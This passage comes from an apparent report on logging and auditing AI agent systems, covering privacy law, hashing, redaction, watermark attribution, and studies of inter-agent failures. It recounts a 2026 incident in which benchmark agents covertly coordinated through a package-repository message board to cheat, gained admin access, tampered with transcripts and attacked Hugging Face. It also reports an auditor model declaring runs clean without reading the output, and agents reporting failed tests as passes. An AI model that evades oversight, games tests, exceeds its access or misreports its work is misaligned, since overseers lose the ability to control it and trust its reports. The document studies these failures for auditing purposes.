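For code, an entry may state a cause: "Rule 12, version 3, sent this application to the credit agent because the amount was above €100." For a model, it may state what went in, what came out, and what repeated runs have since measured. An honest entry for Reyes's refusal could read:

- **Input:** the instructions, model version, settings and notes that the agent received, including one about another customer's unpaid bill.
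- **Output:** the refusal, with the reasoning text as the model produced it, marked as complete, summarised or empty.
- **Later test:** 62% refusals with the other customer's note and 40% without it, in 200 runs each, using the same model version and settings.

The sentence "The agent refused because of the unpaid bill" does not belong in the entry, even if the agent's reasoning contains those words. The shop may record that the model wrote them. Any explanation the law requires the shop to give Reyes must keep to the same limits to be true.

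## Redaction, privacy and missing logs

An accurate log entry about Dana Reyes's refusal also records Tom Hale's unpaid bill. Better logs usually carry this privacy risk, because an investigator can trace personal data through a system only if the records contain the data or something that stands for it. This is a serious argument against full disclosure.

### The case against logging everything

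Monday's email revealed one address to one person. A shop that handled 200 refunds a day and kept complete logs would have records of about 36,000 refunds after six months, and a single break-in could expose every name, address and payment in them. Logging also copies the same data into several places. In the reconstructed trace of the refund, Hale's address appears in five of the nine events, and three of those five belong to Reyes's refund, where nobody would think to look for data about Hale.

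Logs collect business secrets too. If the email tool needs a password, the harness may log it as an argument of the tool call. The orchestrator's instructions may state the amount below which the shop pays refunds without question, and a fraudster could use that figure.

People may also write less in a log if they expect a stranger to read it. An employee with doubts about an address might type "approved" and mention the doubts only in conversation with a colleague. Records that a program writes automatically are less affected, but a company that fears lawsuits can set its programs to record less. OpenTelemetry's conventions already leave out message text by default.

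In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues argue that privacy and cost are reasons to design the evidence better rather than give it up. They suggest logging only the fields the rules require and using redaction, encryption and hashes. They acknowledge that they have not established which of these methods keeps enough detail for an audit.

For passwords, the log can name the credential that a component used and leave out its value, which an investigator doesn't need. For instructions, the log can hold a version number and a hash while the company keeps the text for a court or regulator that needs it. Personal data are harder to redact, because the investigator wants to trace the address in the email.

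### Minimisation, storage limits and erasure

Three GDPR rules directly affect logs. The first two are in Article 5, which the Carter Center quotes. Data minimisation means that a company may process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Storage limitation means that it may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.

The third rule is the right to erasure in Article 17. According to the text in *Right of deletion*, a page from Spain's tax agency (Agencia Tributaria), a company must erase a person's data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data. The website activeMind.legal lists the exceptions, which include data that the company needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The shop could probably refuse to erase Monday's trace while a dispute with Hale was likely, but not forever.

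Under data minimisation, the shop can keep logs but must state what each field is for. A list of the returned notes and their owners would have settled the refund case, and it is one of the least intrusive fields because it leaves out the text of the notes.

Erasure is harder to reconcile with a sealed log, because a hash chain is designed to reveal changes, including erasures. Suppose entry 2 of the memory's log contained Hale's address. The shop could delete the text and keep the entry's hash, b402, so that entry 3 would still verify. But nobody could confirm that b402 had come from the deleted text or that entry 1 was still the original, so an outsider could not tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up.

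The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has considered this conflict for blockchains. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) reject technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. An operator also can't assume it may keep data for as long as the chain exists. If the designers didn't provide for deletion, the operator may have to delete the whole chain. Parts of the guidelines exclude chains that one organisation runs for itself, so they apply to the shop's log mostly by analogy.

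The shop could instead add an entry cancelling the earlier one. The EDPB accepts this in some cases for correcting an error, but it probably wouldn't count as erasure because the original stays readable. The law firm newsletter Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes a similar dispute about a baptismal register. A man who had left the Catholic Church wanted his entry removed, but the Diocese of Ghent only crossed it out, leaving it legible. In October 2026 an adviser to the EU Court of Justice gave a non-binding opinion that he may seek erasure, although the Church may have overriding grounds to keep the entry. If it has none, the adviser said, it must obscure the identifying details but may keep the date and place of the baptism, as long as they no longer identify him. By the same reasoning, the shop might keep the time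 of the search and the number of notes it returned.

### Storing a hash in place of the content

The shop can avoid the problem by never putting the address in the chain. It keeps the address m in a separate store and logs only

c = H(s, m)

where H is the hash function and s is a salt, a long random number that the shop keeps secret. To check the address later, an auditor gets m and s from the shop and recomputes c. To erase the address, the shop deletes m and s. The chain still verifies, because c itself has not changed.

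The salt is essential for short values. If a country has 30 million addresses, an attacker with a laptop that computes a million hashes a second can hash them all in 30 seconds and find the one that matches an unsalted log entry. A refund amount below €1,000 has fewer than 100,000 possible values, and hashing them all takes a tenth of a second. With a secret 128-bit salt, the attacker would also have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each address. At a trillion attempts a second, one address would take about 10¹⁹ years.

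If every copy of Hale's address has its own salt, the copies have different hashes, and an investigator can't tell that the address in the email is the one from note 17 without opening both. The shop could instead use one secret key for all hashes made in the same month. Identical addresses would then have identical hashes, and the investigator could still match them after the shop deleted the key. But until the shop deleted it, anyone with the key could guess addresses as easily as if there were no salt, and the shop could not delete the key for Hale alone.

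Hashes also can't reveal information that an investigator doesn't already suspect is there. She can use one to confirm a suspicion about a particular address, but she would not notice that the email also contained a phone number. If the model shortened "Mill Road" to "Mill Rd", the hashes would not match.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats a salted hash as personal data as long as someone can link it to a person. It prefers keyed hashes to readable text, but in the same guidelines it advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain. A "perfectly hiding" commitment serves the same purpose as a salted hash and is safer. Once the operator has deleted the original data and the secret value used to check them, no amount of computing can recover the data from the commitment.

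### Redacting fields

Redaction replaces a value with a label before anybody reads the log, which can destroy the evidence an investigator needs. If every address were replaced by "[ADDRESS]", Monday's email would read "A courier will collect the lamp from [ADDRESS]" and would look correct even if the original address were wrong.

Numbered labels avoid this. If the redaction program writes "[ADDRESS-1]" for Hale's address and "[ADDRESS-2]" for Reyes's throughout the trace, an investigator can see that the email and note 17 both contain ADDRESS-1 and that note 21 does not. She can follow the leak without learning where either customer lives. The program needs a table that matches each value to its number, which the shop has to protect and eventually delete.

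Redaction programs also miss identifying details. One that looks for street names and postcodes would leave "the yellow house opposite the bakery" in the log. Redacting text after sealing it breaks the seal, so the shop should redact first or seal hashes of the separate fields.

### Encrypting the log and deleting the key

The shop could also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key. When Hale asks for erasure, the shop deletes his key, which makes every passage encrypted with it unreadable, even in backups. The EDPB warns that this works only if nobody has copied the key and only until someone breaks the encryption method, which is a risk for a log that a company keeps indefinitely.

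The method is particularly weak after a leak like this one. On Monday the shop's software hadn't detected Hale's address in the draft, so it would have encrypted the draft with Reyes's key. Deleting Hale's key would leave his address readable in the two copies the leak created, the draft and the sent email.

Instead, the software could follow the cautious labelling rule and treat the draft as containing data about every customer whose notes were in the context. It would then encrypt the draft so that both keys were needed to read it. But if Reyes had her data erased, Hale could no longer read the draft, which he might need to prove that the shop disclosed his address.

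### Which audit questions survive erasure

With any of these methods, the log can also record whether each returned note belonged to the customer named in the order. This yes-or-no field contains no name or address, and it lets an auditor check the rule that only the right customer's notes may be used. After an erasure, though, nobody can repeat the comparison, so the auditor has to trust the program that made it. The methods differ more in what they preserve for the other two questions. The table assumes that the shop has erased Hale's data and kept the yes-or-no field.

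| Method | What happened? | Which component was responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate salts, now deleted | A search returned another customer's note, but nobody can show that the address came from it | The search is a suspect |
| One shared key, now deleted | The same unknown address was in the note and the email | The search |
| Plain labels | The email contained an address, perhaps the right one | The search is a suspect, if anything went wrong |
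| Numbered labels, table deleted | The email contained the address from the other customer's note | The search |
| Hale's encryption key deleted | The email is still readable, but the note is not | The search is a suspect |

Numbered labels and shared-key hashes preserve the most information in this case, because they show where the same value occurs without revealing it. Both depend on a program recognising the address every time it occurs.

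### Different records for different readers

The shop could give different versions of the log to different readers. It could publish the standing disclosure and yearly totals, such as the number of emails that contained another customer's data. An auditor could receive the traces with numbered labels and salted hashes. A regulator or court could also demand the text and the salts.

Each group could answer different questions about the refund. The public could learn that such mix-ups happen, but not what went wrong on Monday or whether the totals were accurate. The auditor could find the faulty search and check the rule. To test whether the shop had labelled the addresses honestly, she could have the shop open a random selection of fields, then recompute their hashes. The regulator could read everything, including any passage the redaction program had missed.

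Outsiders who receive only hashes may have fewer legal duties than the shop. In October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed its position on a proposal to amend the GDPR. This proposal is separate from the law that changed the AI Act's dates. *Digital rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the Council wants to clarify when data with names replaced by codes are personal data. Under its position, which follows an existing court ruling, the same data may be personal for a company that can identify the people, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to do so. This would make it easier for a witness to store the shop's hashes.

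Access tiers do not reduce the amount of data in the full log. Anyone who breaks into the log storage gets everything the regulator can see, so the shop still needs to delete data it no longer has a reason to keep.

### Writing the agent's identity into the text

Sometimes no log survives, or the only text an investigator has is a paragraph that somebody copied into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method for finding out which agent wrote which part. They published it in March 2026 and call it implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly changes its choice of words:

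1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as usual.
2. A program uses the agent's key and the preceding text to shuffle the vocabulary.
3. It raises some scores and lowers others slightly, following a pattern that the key also determines, and undoes the shuffle.
4. The agent picks its next token using the changed scores.

The shuffle makes the pattern favour different tokens in different places, so a reader sees only ordinary text. An auditor with the keys can repeat the shuffle and calculate xⱼ(a), which measures how well token j fits the pattern of agent a. One token shows very little, so the auditor averages the values over a window of w tokens that starts at position t:

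f(t, a) = (1 / w) · (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a))

The average tends to be positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the others. Where the leading agent changes, the program looks for a boundary between two authors. The researchers used windows of 64 tokens.

They tested the method on groups of four, five and six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 tasks for each combination of group size and arrangement. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, the agents communicate through a central one, and in a tree they form branches. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model.

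| Method | Tokens attributed to the right agent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek V3.1 reads the text | 19–32% |
| A statistical model compares the text with a prototype for each agent | 73–77% |
| Two existing text watermarks, with a separate key for each agent | 74–84% |
| Implicit execution tracing | 82–87% |

The new method scored between 0.818 and 0.867. The two language models did little better than guessing among four to six agents. Hidden signals clearly help, but in each setting the new method was only 2 to 7 percentage points better than the best existing watermark.

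Replacing names and email addresses with labels barely affected the signal, apart from small drops in accuracy in two of the six-agent settings, so a company could redact a text and still identify its authors. Heavier rewriting lowered accuracy more. When the researchers gave the program the true boundaries, translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

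Accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems did not fall significantly. But the test used only 100 problems of each type, so it could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

### Finding the agent at fault without names

A second test used the Who&When benchmark of failed runs. The researchers removed every agent's name from the transcripts and asked Llama 3.1 8B which agent had caused the failure. When they used the hidden signal to recover which agent wrote each passage, the model named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of runs, depending on how it read the transcript. Without the signal, it succeeded in 0% to 4.2%. These percentages don't measure how often the method identified the author of a passage.

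The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a reader can hardly name the right agent when every agent in the transcript has the same name. With the original names and no hidden signal, the same model found the agent at fault in 35% to 54% of runs. The recovered names also gave little help in finding the faulty step, raising accuracy from 3–10% to 4–15%.

### What the final text can't reveal

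The program also recovers the order in which the authors' passages appear, but not the order in which the agents communicated. The recovered passage order has a similarity of 0.912 to 0.949 to the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. Private messages that never reached the final text leave no signal in it. For example, if the orchestrator consulted the records agent ten times before the email agent wrote a paragraph, the paragraph shows only the email agent.

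*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, includes this kind of recovery among its answers to the privacy objection because it needs few logs. They acknowledge that the method cannot check whether a system followed its rules or repair an altered record. Yi Nian is the first author of both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

The method would add almost nothing in the refund case. It would attribute the whole email, including Hale's address, to the email agent, because that agent produced its tokens. It could not show that the address came from note 17, and it could not detect the memory search, because an ordinary program carried it out.

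The method is better suited to a report that agents from several companies wrote together. If one paragraph contains a false claim, an auditor could find out whose agent wrote it without asking any company for its logs. This works only if every company used the method when its agents wrote the text and the auditor has all their keys. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't change the token scores in this way, so the model's provider would have to build the method in.

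## What deployed systems record

Companies rarely publish their agents' logs, so most evidence about systems in use is indirect. It comes from surveys of logging methods, public recordings of agents at work, product documentation and open-source code.

### What logging methods capture

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 and compares 16 logging methods on three questions.

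| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where does the method log? | Across a whole run, at each call to a model or tool, or at exchanges between agents and other components |
| What does it log? | The agents involved and their state, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, permissions |
| How does it log? | Through code inside the agent's program, or by intercepting traffic at the program's edge |

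Most of the methods record individual calls, commonly with their inputs and results. Coverage of other information is less consistent. The survey names five methods that record communication between agents or other components, three that record permissions and two that record reasoning. A logging program can copy a tool call as it passes through, but it can record a permission or a reason only if some component supplies it explicitly. To log communication, it must also record who took part and how they were connected.

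AgentSight, one of the intercepting methods, works outside the agent's program and reads the agent's traffic with the model and its requests to the operating system. It can record actions that the developer forgot to log, but it may not be able to link each action to its task. The survey found few methods that combine this outside view with detailed information from inside the program.

The comparison shows what researchers know how to record, which may differ from what a bank or a shop records. The survey excludes industrial documentation that lacks enough technical detail, and its list of tools omits closed commercial services. None of its ten criteria covers how long logs are kept or whether someone could alter them.

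### Failures between agents

Messages between agents matter because a system can break a rule even if each agent seems to act reasonably. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five simulated company workflows where each agent sees only part of the work. Each model was tested in every workflow, for a total of 1,158 runs. A failure counted only if the breach was real, an exchange or handoff between agents had contributed to it, and an auditor cited the recorded steps that showed this.

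| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate one customer | Their payments together exceed the company's cap | 47 of 60 |
| An agent investigates an incident that a powerful vice president blames on a supplier | The agent's public finding wrongly blames the supplier | 20% of 120 |
| Sales information passes through several documents | The customer's email misstates whether a discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 |
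| An assistant asks a specialist agent for data on a user's behalf | The user receives restricted data | 70 of 90 |
| A coordinator assigns a contract review | The work bypasses the reviewer who has the necessary policy evidence | 149 of 240 |

When an intern made the same claim, the agent wrongly blamed the supplier in only 1.7% of runs. These rates do not apply to real companies, because the researchers designed the workflows to expose such failures.

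The restricted-data workflow closely resembles the refund case. In one run, a user named Alex, who was allowed to see six fields, asked about a project's budget. The assistant forwarded the question without stating who was asking or what that person could see. The finance agent returned four more fields, including a sealed bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed them on. The specialist agents had a way to check a requester's permissions, but none used it for that purpose in any of the 90 runs.

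Ma and colleagues then required every handoff to include the requester's identity, the subject of the question and the permitted fields. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted data reached the user. The true failure rate could still be as high as 16%.

The researchers also tested whether a model could find the failures by reading the records. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a problem in all 44 runs with the target failure, but also in 33 of 56 runs without it. Some of those extra reports described other real faults. When the model had to follow a fixed report format and use the audit tools, 80 of its 81 findings cited passages that a program could locate. With a short free-text prompt, 42 of its 87 findings did.

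Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18 of the 44 failures. According to its transcripts, it missed the others because it issued commands to inspect the records and then declared runs clean before the output arrived. An operator that uses a model as an auditor should therefore keep the auditor's transcripts too.

### Steps without a recipient

Ma and colleagues could record everything in their own simulations. They also ran the auditing program on 100 public traces from seven agent frameworks, taken from the collection published with the MAST list of failure types. Of these, 64 were plain text, 27 were message sequences and nine were structured records. All 100 contained at least one step without an explicit recipient.

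When a log doesn't record recipients, it can be impossible to establish who told whom. Suppose the shop's log has three entries in a row, none of which names a recipient: the orchestrator requests a confirmation email, the records agent states an address, and the email agent reports that the draft is ready. The records agent seems to have given the address to the email agent, but it may have been answering an earlier question from the orchestrator about Tom Hale. The email agent could then have found the address in the shared memory. An investigator who assumes that each agent addresses the next one in the log may blame the records agent for a fault in the memory search.

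If a system has m components, a message without a recipient could have gone to any combination of the others, which gives

2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1

possibilities. For the shop's five components, that is 15. Three such messages have 15³, or 3,375, possible combinations of recipients. Common sense excludes most of them, but the log does not.

When a log doesn't record a message's recipient, the investigator also can't use Lamport's rule for messages to work out the order of events. She can leave out the link, and may then miss the real cause, or link the message to every component and suspect them all. She also can't clear a component, because she would have to show that it never received the message. Ma and colleagues didn't guess at unknown recipients, and never took one agent speaking after another as proof that the two had exchanged a message. A log of each agent's inputs would often identify the recipient,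 because the message would appear in that agent's context.

The finding needs some caution because the traces come from research frameworks, and about half come from runs with the older GPT-4o. A trace counted if even one step lacked a recipient, so the figure does not measure how much of each trace is affected. Some frameworks also let every agent read a shared conversation, so a description of the design can supply the missing recipients.

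Incomplete traces can still be useful. The auditing program reported a problem in 29 of the 100 traces. In several, one agent had made an error or expressed doubt, and a later agent presented the result as fact. All seven findings in traces from HyperAgent, a coding framework, involved the status of a check or an action, such as a failed test that another agent reported as a success.

### What developers publish about their agents

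Outsiders have to rely mostly on what developers disclose about commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, with 45 items of information about each, collected from public sources.

| Publicly documented feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
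| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation without a documented way to stop it | 4 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| Support for the A2A protocol between agents | 6 |

The index also covers memory, but the paper's main findings don't include a count for it. The figures for traces describe what users can see, which may differ from what the company stores. A product might show every action on screen and delete the record an hour later, or keep a full log that users never see.

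For many of the 13 business platforms in the index, public information does not show whether anyone can monitor individual runs. All six agents that support A2A, which lets agents exchange work with each other, belong to this group. The businesses that use these platforms may not see everything either. With HubSpot's agent builder, for example, a business configures the agent but can't inspect the underlying model's behaviour, and HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use it.

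Agents can also make websites' logs less useful. Six products identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, so their visits could look like a person's in the logs. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the products' behaviour. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. In the index, "None found" means no public information was found, while "None" means confirmed absence. A product with no documented trace may have an excellent internal log, and products may have changed since the end of 2025.

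### How long transcripts last

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, sets a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial accounts. Claude Code also keeps plain-text transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days so that the user can resume a session. For the API, which other companies' programs use to call Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days, with exceptions such as legal duties and enforcement of the company's usage policy.

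Organisations can also obtain records through Anthropic's Compliance API. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which also covers the agent product Cowork, lists much longer default retention periods for this service. For consumers, the retention period depends on whether they let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, according to an older edition of its *Data policies*.

| Record | Default period |
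|---|---|
| Claude Code, commercial account, on Anthropic's servers | 30 days |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | 30 days, adjustable |
| Inputs and outputs sent through the API | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' machines, held for the Compliance API | 6 years, or the organisation's own limit |
| Cowork sessions in the cloud, held for the Compliance API | No default period |
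| Claude Code, consumer account (older edition) | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |

Dana Reyes complained after one day. If she had complained after five weeks, a shop relying on the 30-day defaults might have had no transcript left. The 30-day periods are also shorter than the six months the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. A company using such an agent in a high-risk system would have to extend the period or export the logs.

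The copies on users' computers are also easy to alter, so on their own they would rank at the lowest of Nian and colleagues' integrity levels. The retention period does not show whether a transcript identifies the source of each note the agent read.

### What public code can show

Open-source code lets outsiders check what a program records by default. Dai and colleagues used it to search 16 frameworks for logs that outsiders could verify, and readers can use it to confirm that SWE-agent discards some tool calls. But only seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index publish the code of their framework or harness.

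Nian and colleagues report a larger scan of public code with Agent Audit, a program that looks for security faults in agent software. Agent Audit produced 617 findings in six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a model without checking it. Nian and colleagues conclude that agent software is generally not ready for audits, because a system that lacks basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

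This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan counted security faults, not missing log fields. How secure a tool is doesn't determine what it logs. For example, a tool that runs any command a model writes may still log every command. The total may also include false alarms, because only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

Public code also can't show how a company has configured or extended the software. A bank might send every tool call through its own logging gateway, while another company might switch off the default logs to save money. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, cited by Wang, Sun and colleagues, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature system for governing them. These self-reported figures give a rough idea of how prepared companies are, but they do not measure their logs.

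### Why developers may record less

Developers have reasons to keep logs small. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* cites the cost of logging as an obstacle to monitoring and gives the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients.

Reading the logs may be more expensive than storing them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the auditing program used an average of about 304,000 input tokens and seven minutes per run. At that rate, a shop with 200 refunds a day would need about 61 million tokens and 24 hours of processing to check one day's work. Good records can reduce this processing. When the program had a simple map of which components had contacted one another, it used 22% fewer tokens than without one and still found every target failure. It could not draw such a map reliably from a log that omitted recipients.

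Delay is a weaker objection to simple logging, since Aegis and the proxy in Dai and colleagues' experiments added only milliseconds to each call. More elaborate processing can take longer. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe FOAP, which uses a language model to convert log entries into a common format while the agents run. Its processing time grew as events became more complex and more arrived at once.

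Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with traceability. Anthropic offers "zero data retention" to customers who do not want a model provider to keep their data. Under this arrangement, the company does not store prompts or responses after the API returns an answer, and the Compliance API does not capture sessions on users' machines. A break-in at the provider would then expose less customer data, but an investigator would lose the provider's copies of the model calls, which Dai and colleagues used to check their own outside record. The shop could still keep a complete log, but another independent party would need to hold a copy.

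## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of traceability

OpenAI let outsiders read most of its records of a large multi-agent failure. On 20 July 2026, it copied about 20 million files and folders from a package repository, an internal service from which its agents could install software. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz". Agents had been using them as a message board, and about 700 of the agents had gone on to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

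In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) pieced together the entries, most of which were fragments of files. They recovered more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI.

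OpenAI was testing these agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a known weakness in a program, and had meant to isolate them from one another. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could not do their task found one another while looking for a way to cheat.

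### An empty log of declared messages

The design listed no channel between these agents, so a log of declared channels would have contained no messages between them. An auditor who relied on that log would have concluded that all 1,200 agents had worked alone.

The agents wrote their messages as the names of folders in the repository. This took only the permissions they needed to install packages. Their transcripts recorded these actions, but as calls to a software service. OpenAI had also given many agents the same login for the repository. If the repository's log identified users only by login, it could not have shown which agent created which folder.

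An inventory based on read and write access would have included the package repository, but one based on each service's purpose would probably have omitted it, because package repositories are not normally installed to carry messages.

Agents had used message boards before the one in July. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the repository asking others to upload a missing file. An internal team saw an agent using a board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy traffic from agents brought the repository down on 4 July. OpenAI switched to an empty repository on 6 July and resumed the tests the next day. By 8 July, agents had a new board.

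Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. So at least two groups of staff had seen the undeclared channel, but their knowledge did not reach the people who could have closed it.

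Watching one board would not have been enough either, because Wijk and colleagues found agents also communicating through other parts of the repository, external file services and Hugging Face data sets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the repository during the incident. When its responders shut the system down on 20 July, they disabled 311 sections that agents had used for messages.

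### Six days with the records

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They worked from the 1.2 million board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request any further data.

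The first transcripts the investigators received gave an incomplete picture. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

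For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93. For each of six others, they found an agent that had probably written it.

The board served as a record outside the transcripts, so checking its messages against them is a practical way to estimate coverage without knowing the true number of actions. Of 100 messages, 93 were traced, so the true share is probably between 86% and 97%. The test cannot detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, because both the messages and the transcripts were chosen through this board.

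Some messages were untraceable because a transcript ended too early. Others were sent during periods missing from the transcript because an agent's computing environment had reset to an earlier state. A reset also removed the missing period from the agent's context, but the messages stayed on the board. One agent later noted in its reasoning that it had found messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

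Neither set of records had a seal that outsiders could check. Agents gained administrator access to the repository around 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially changed. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The 7% figure and OpenAI's statement may refer to different logs or different runs. Until somebody reconciles them, an auditor should not assume that a transcript is intact just because it came from the company's own system.

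### Rebuilding times and assignments

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators instead looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. If T(m) and T(n) are the known times of steps m and n, the estimate for a step k between them is

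T(k) = T(m) + (k − m) / (n − m) · (T(n) − T(m))

If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, the method would estimate 10:10 for step 220. To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These tests over-represent parts of a transcript where known times are close together. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

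This is accurate enough to show the hour in which hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but not which of two agents acted first within the same minute. To determine that, an investigator needs to link the writing of a message to its reading, as in Lamport's rules.

The investigators used the same kind of link to find out who had given work to whom. A model picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, and a program matched the two lists. The matched set contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board held, partly because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The set is therefore more useful for following a particular assignment than for counting messages.

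The agent that started the board later handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger remaining budget. The new agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

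The investigators at first mistook part of the coordinator's name for a phase of a project, and corrected this only on their third visit. Names were also unreliable because any agent could post under any name. After one accidentally posted as another on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages. That day, 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the board's total. The investigators could confirm who wrote any other message only by finding the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

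### Too much to read

Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each would take about 1,167 hours, or 146 eight-hour days. In six eight-hour days, three people could have read about 8,600 of them, with no time left for the transcripts.

The transcripts were far longer, many of them several million tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300.

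The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model. Sol searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or considering whether to alert a human. These searches and the other analyses produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

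Wijk and colleagues report several problems with Sol's analysis. Sol missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent described a harmful change at Hugging Face misleadingly, Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but could not rule them out, especially since agents running on Sol had cooperated in activity that those agents knew was unwanted.

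The findings therefore deserve different degrees of trust. A second program can recount the messages and check the estimated times. Claims about how often agents reasoned in a certain way depend much more on Sol's judgement, because Sol chose most of the passages that people read. If OpenAI had allowed it, a model from another company could have read a random sample of the same transcripts as a check.

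### What each record would have missed

Hugging Face had also investigated the attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion, and that the company then used its own agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the logs of an outside computing environment used by the attacking agents, and compared them with its own platform's logs.

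The two companies had no common identifier for the events, and it took them a week to connect their records. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems, but nothing yet linked this to the intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's repository and the same account at the third company. These details served as a shared trace identifier, but only because both companies had kept them and were willing to compare them.

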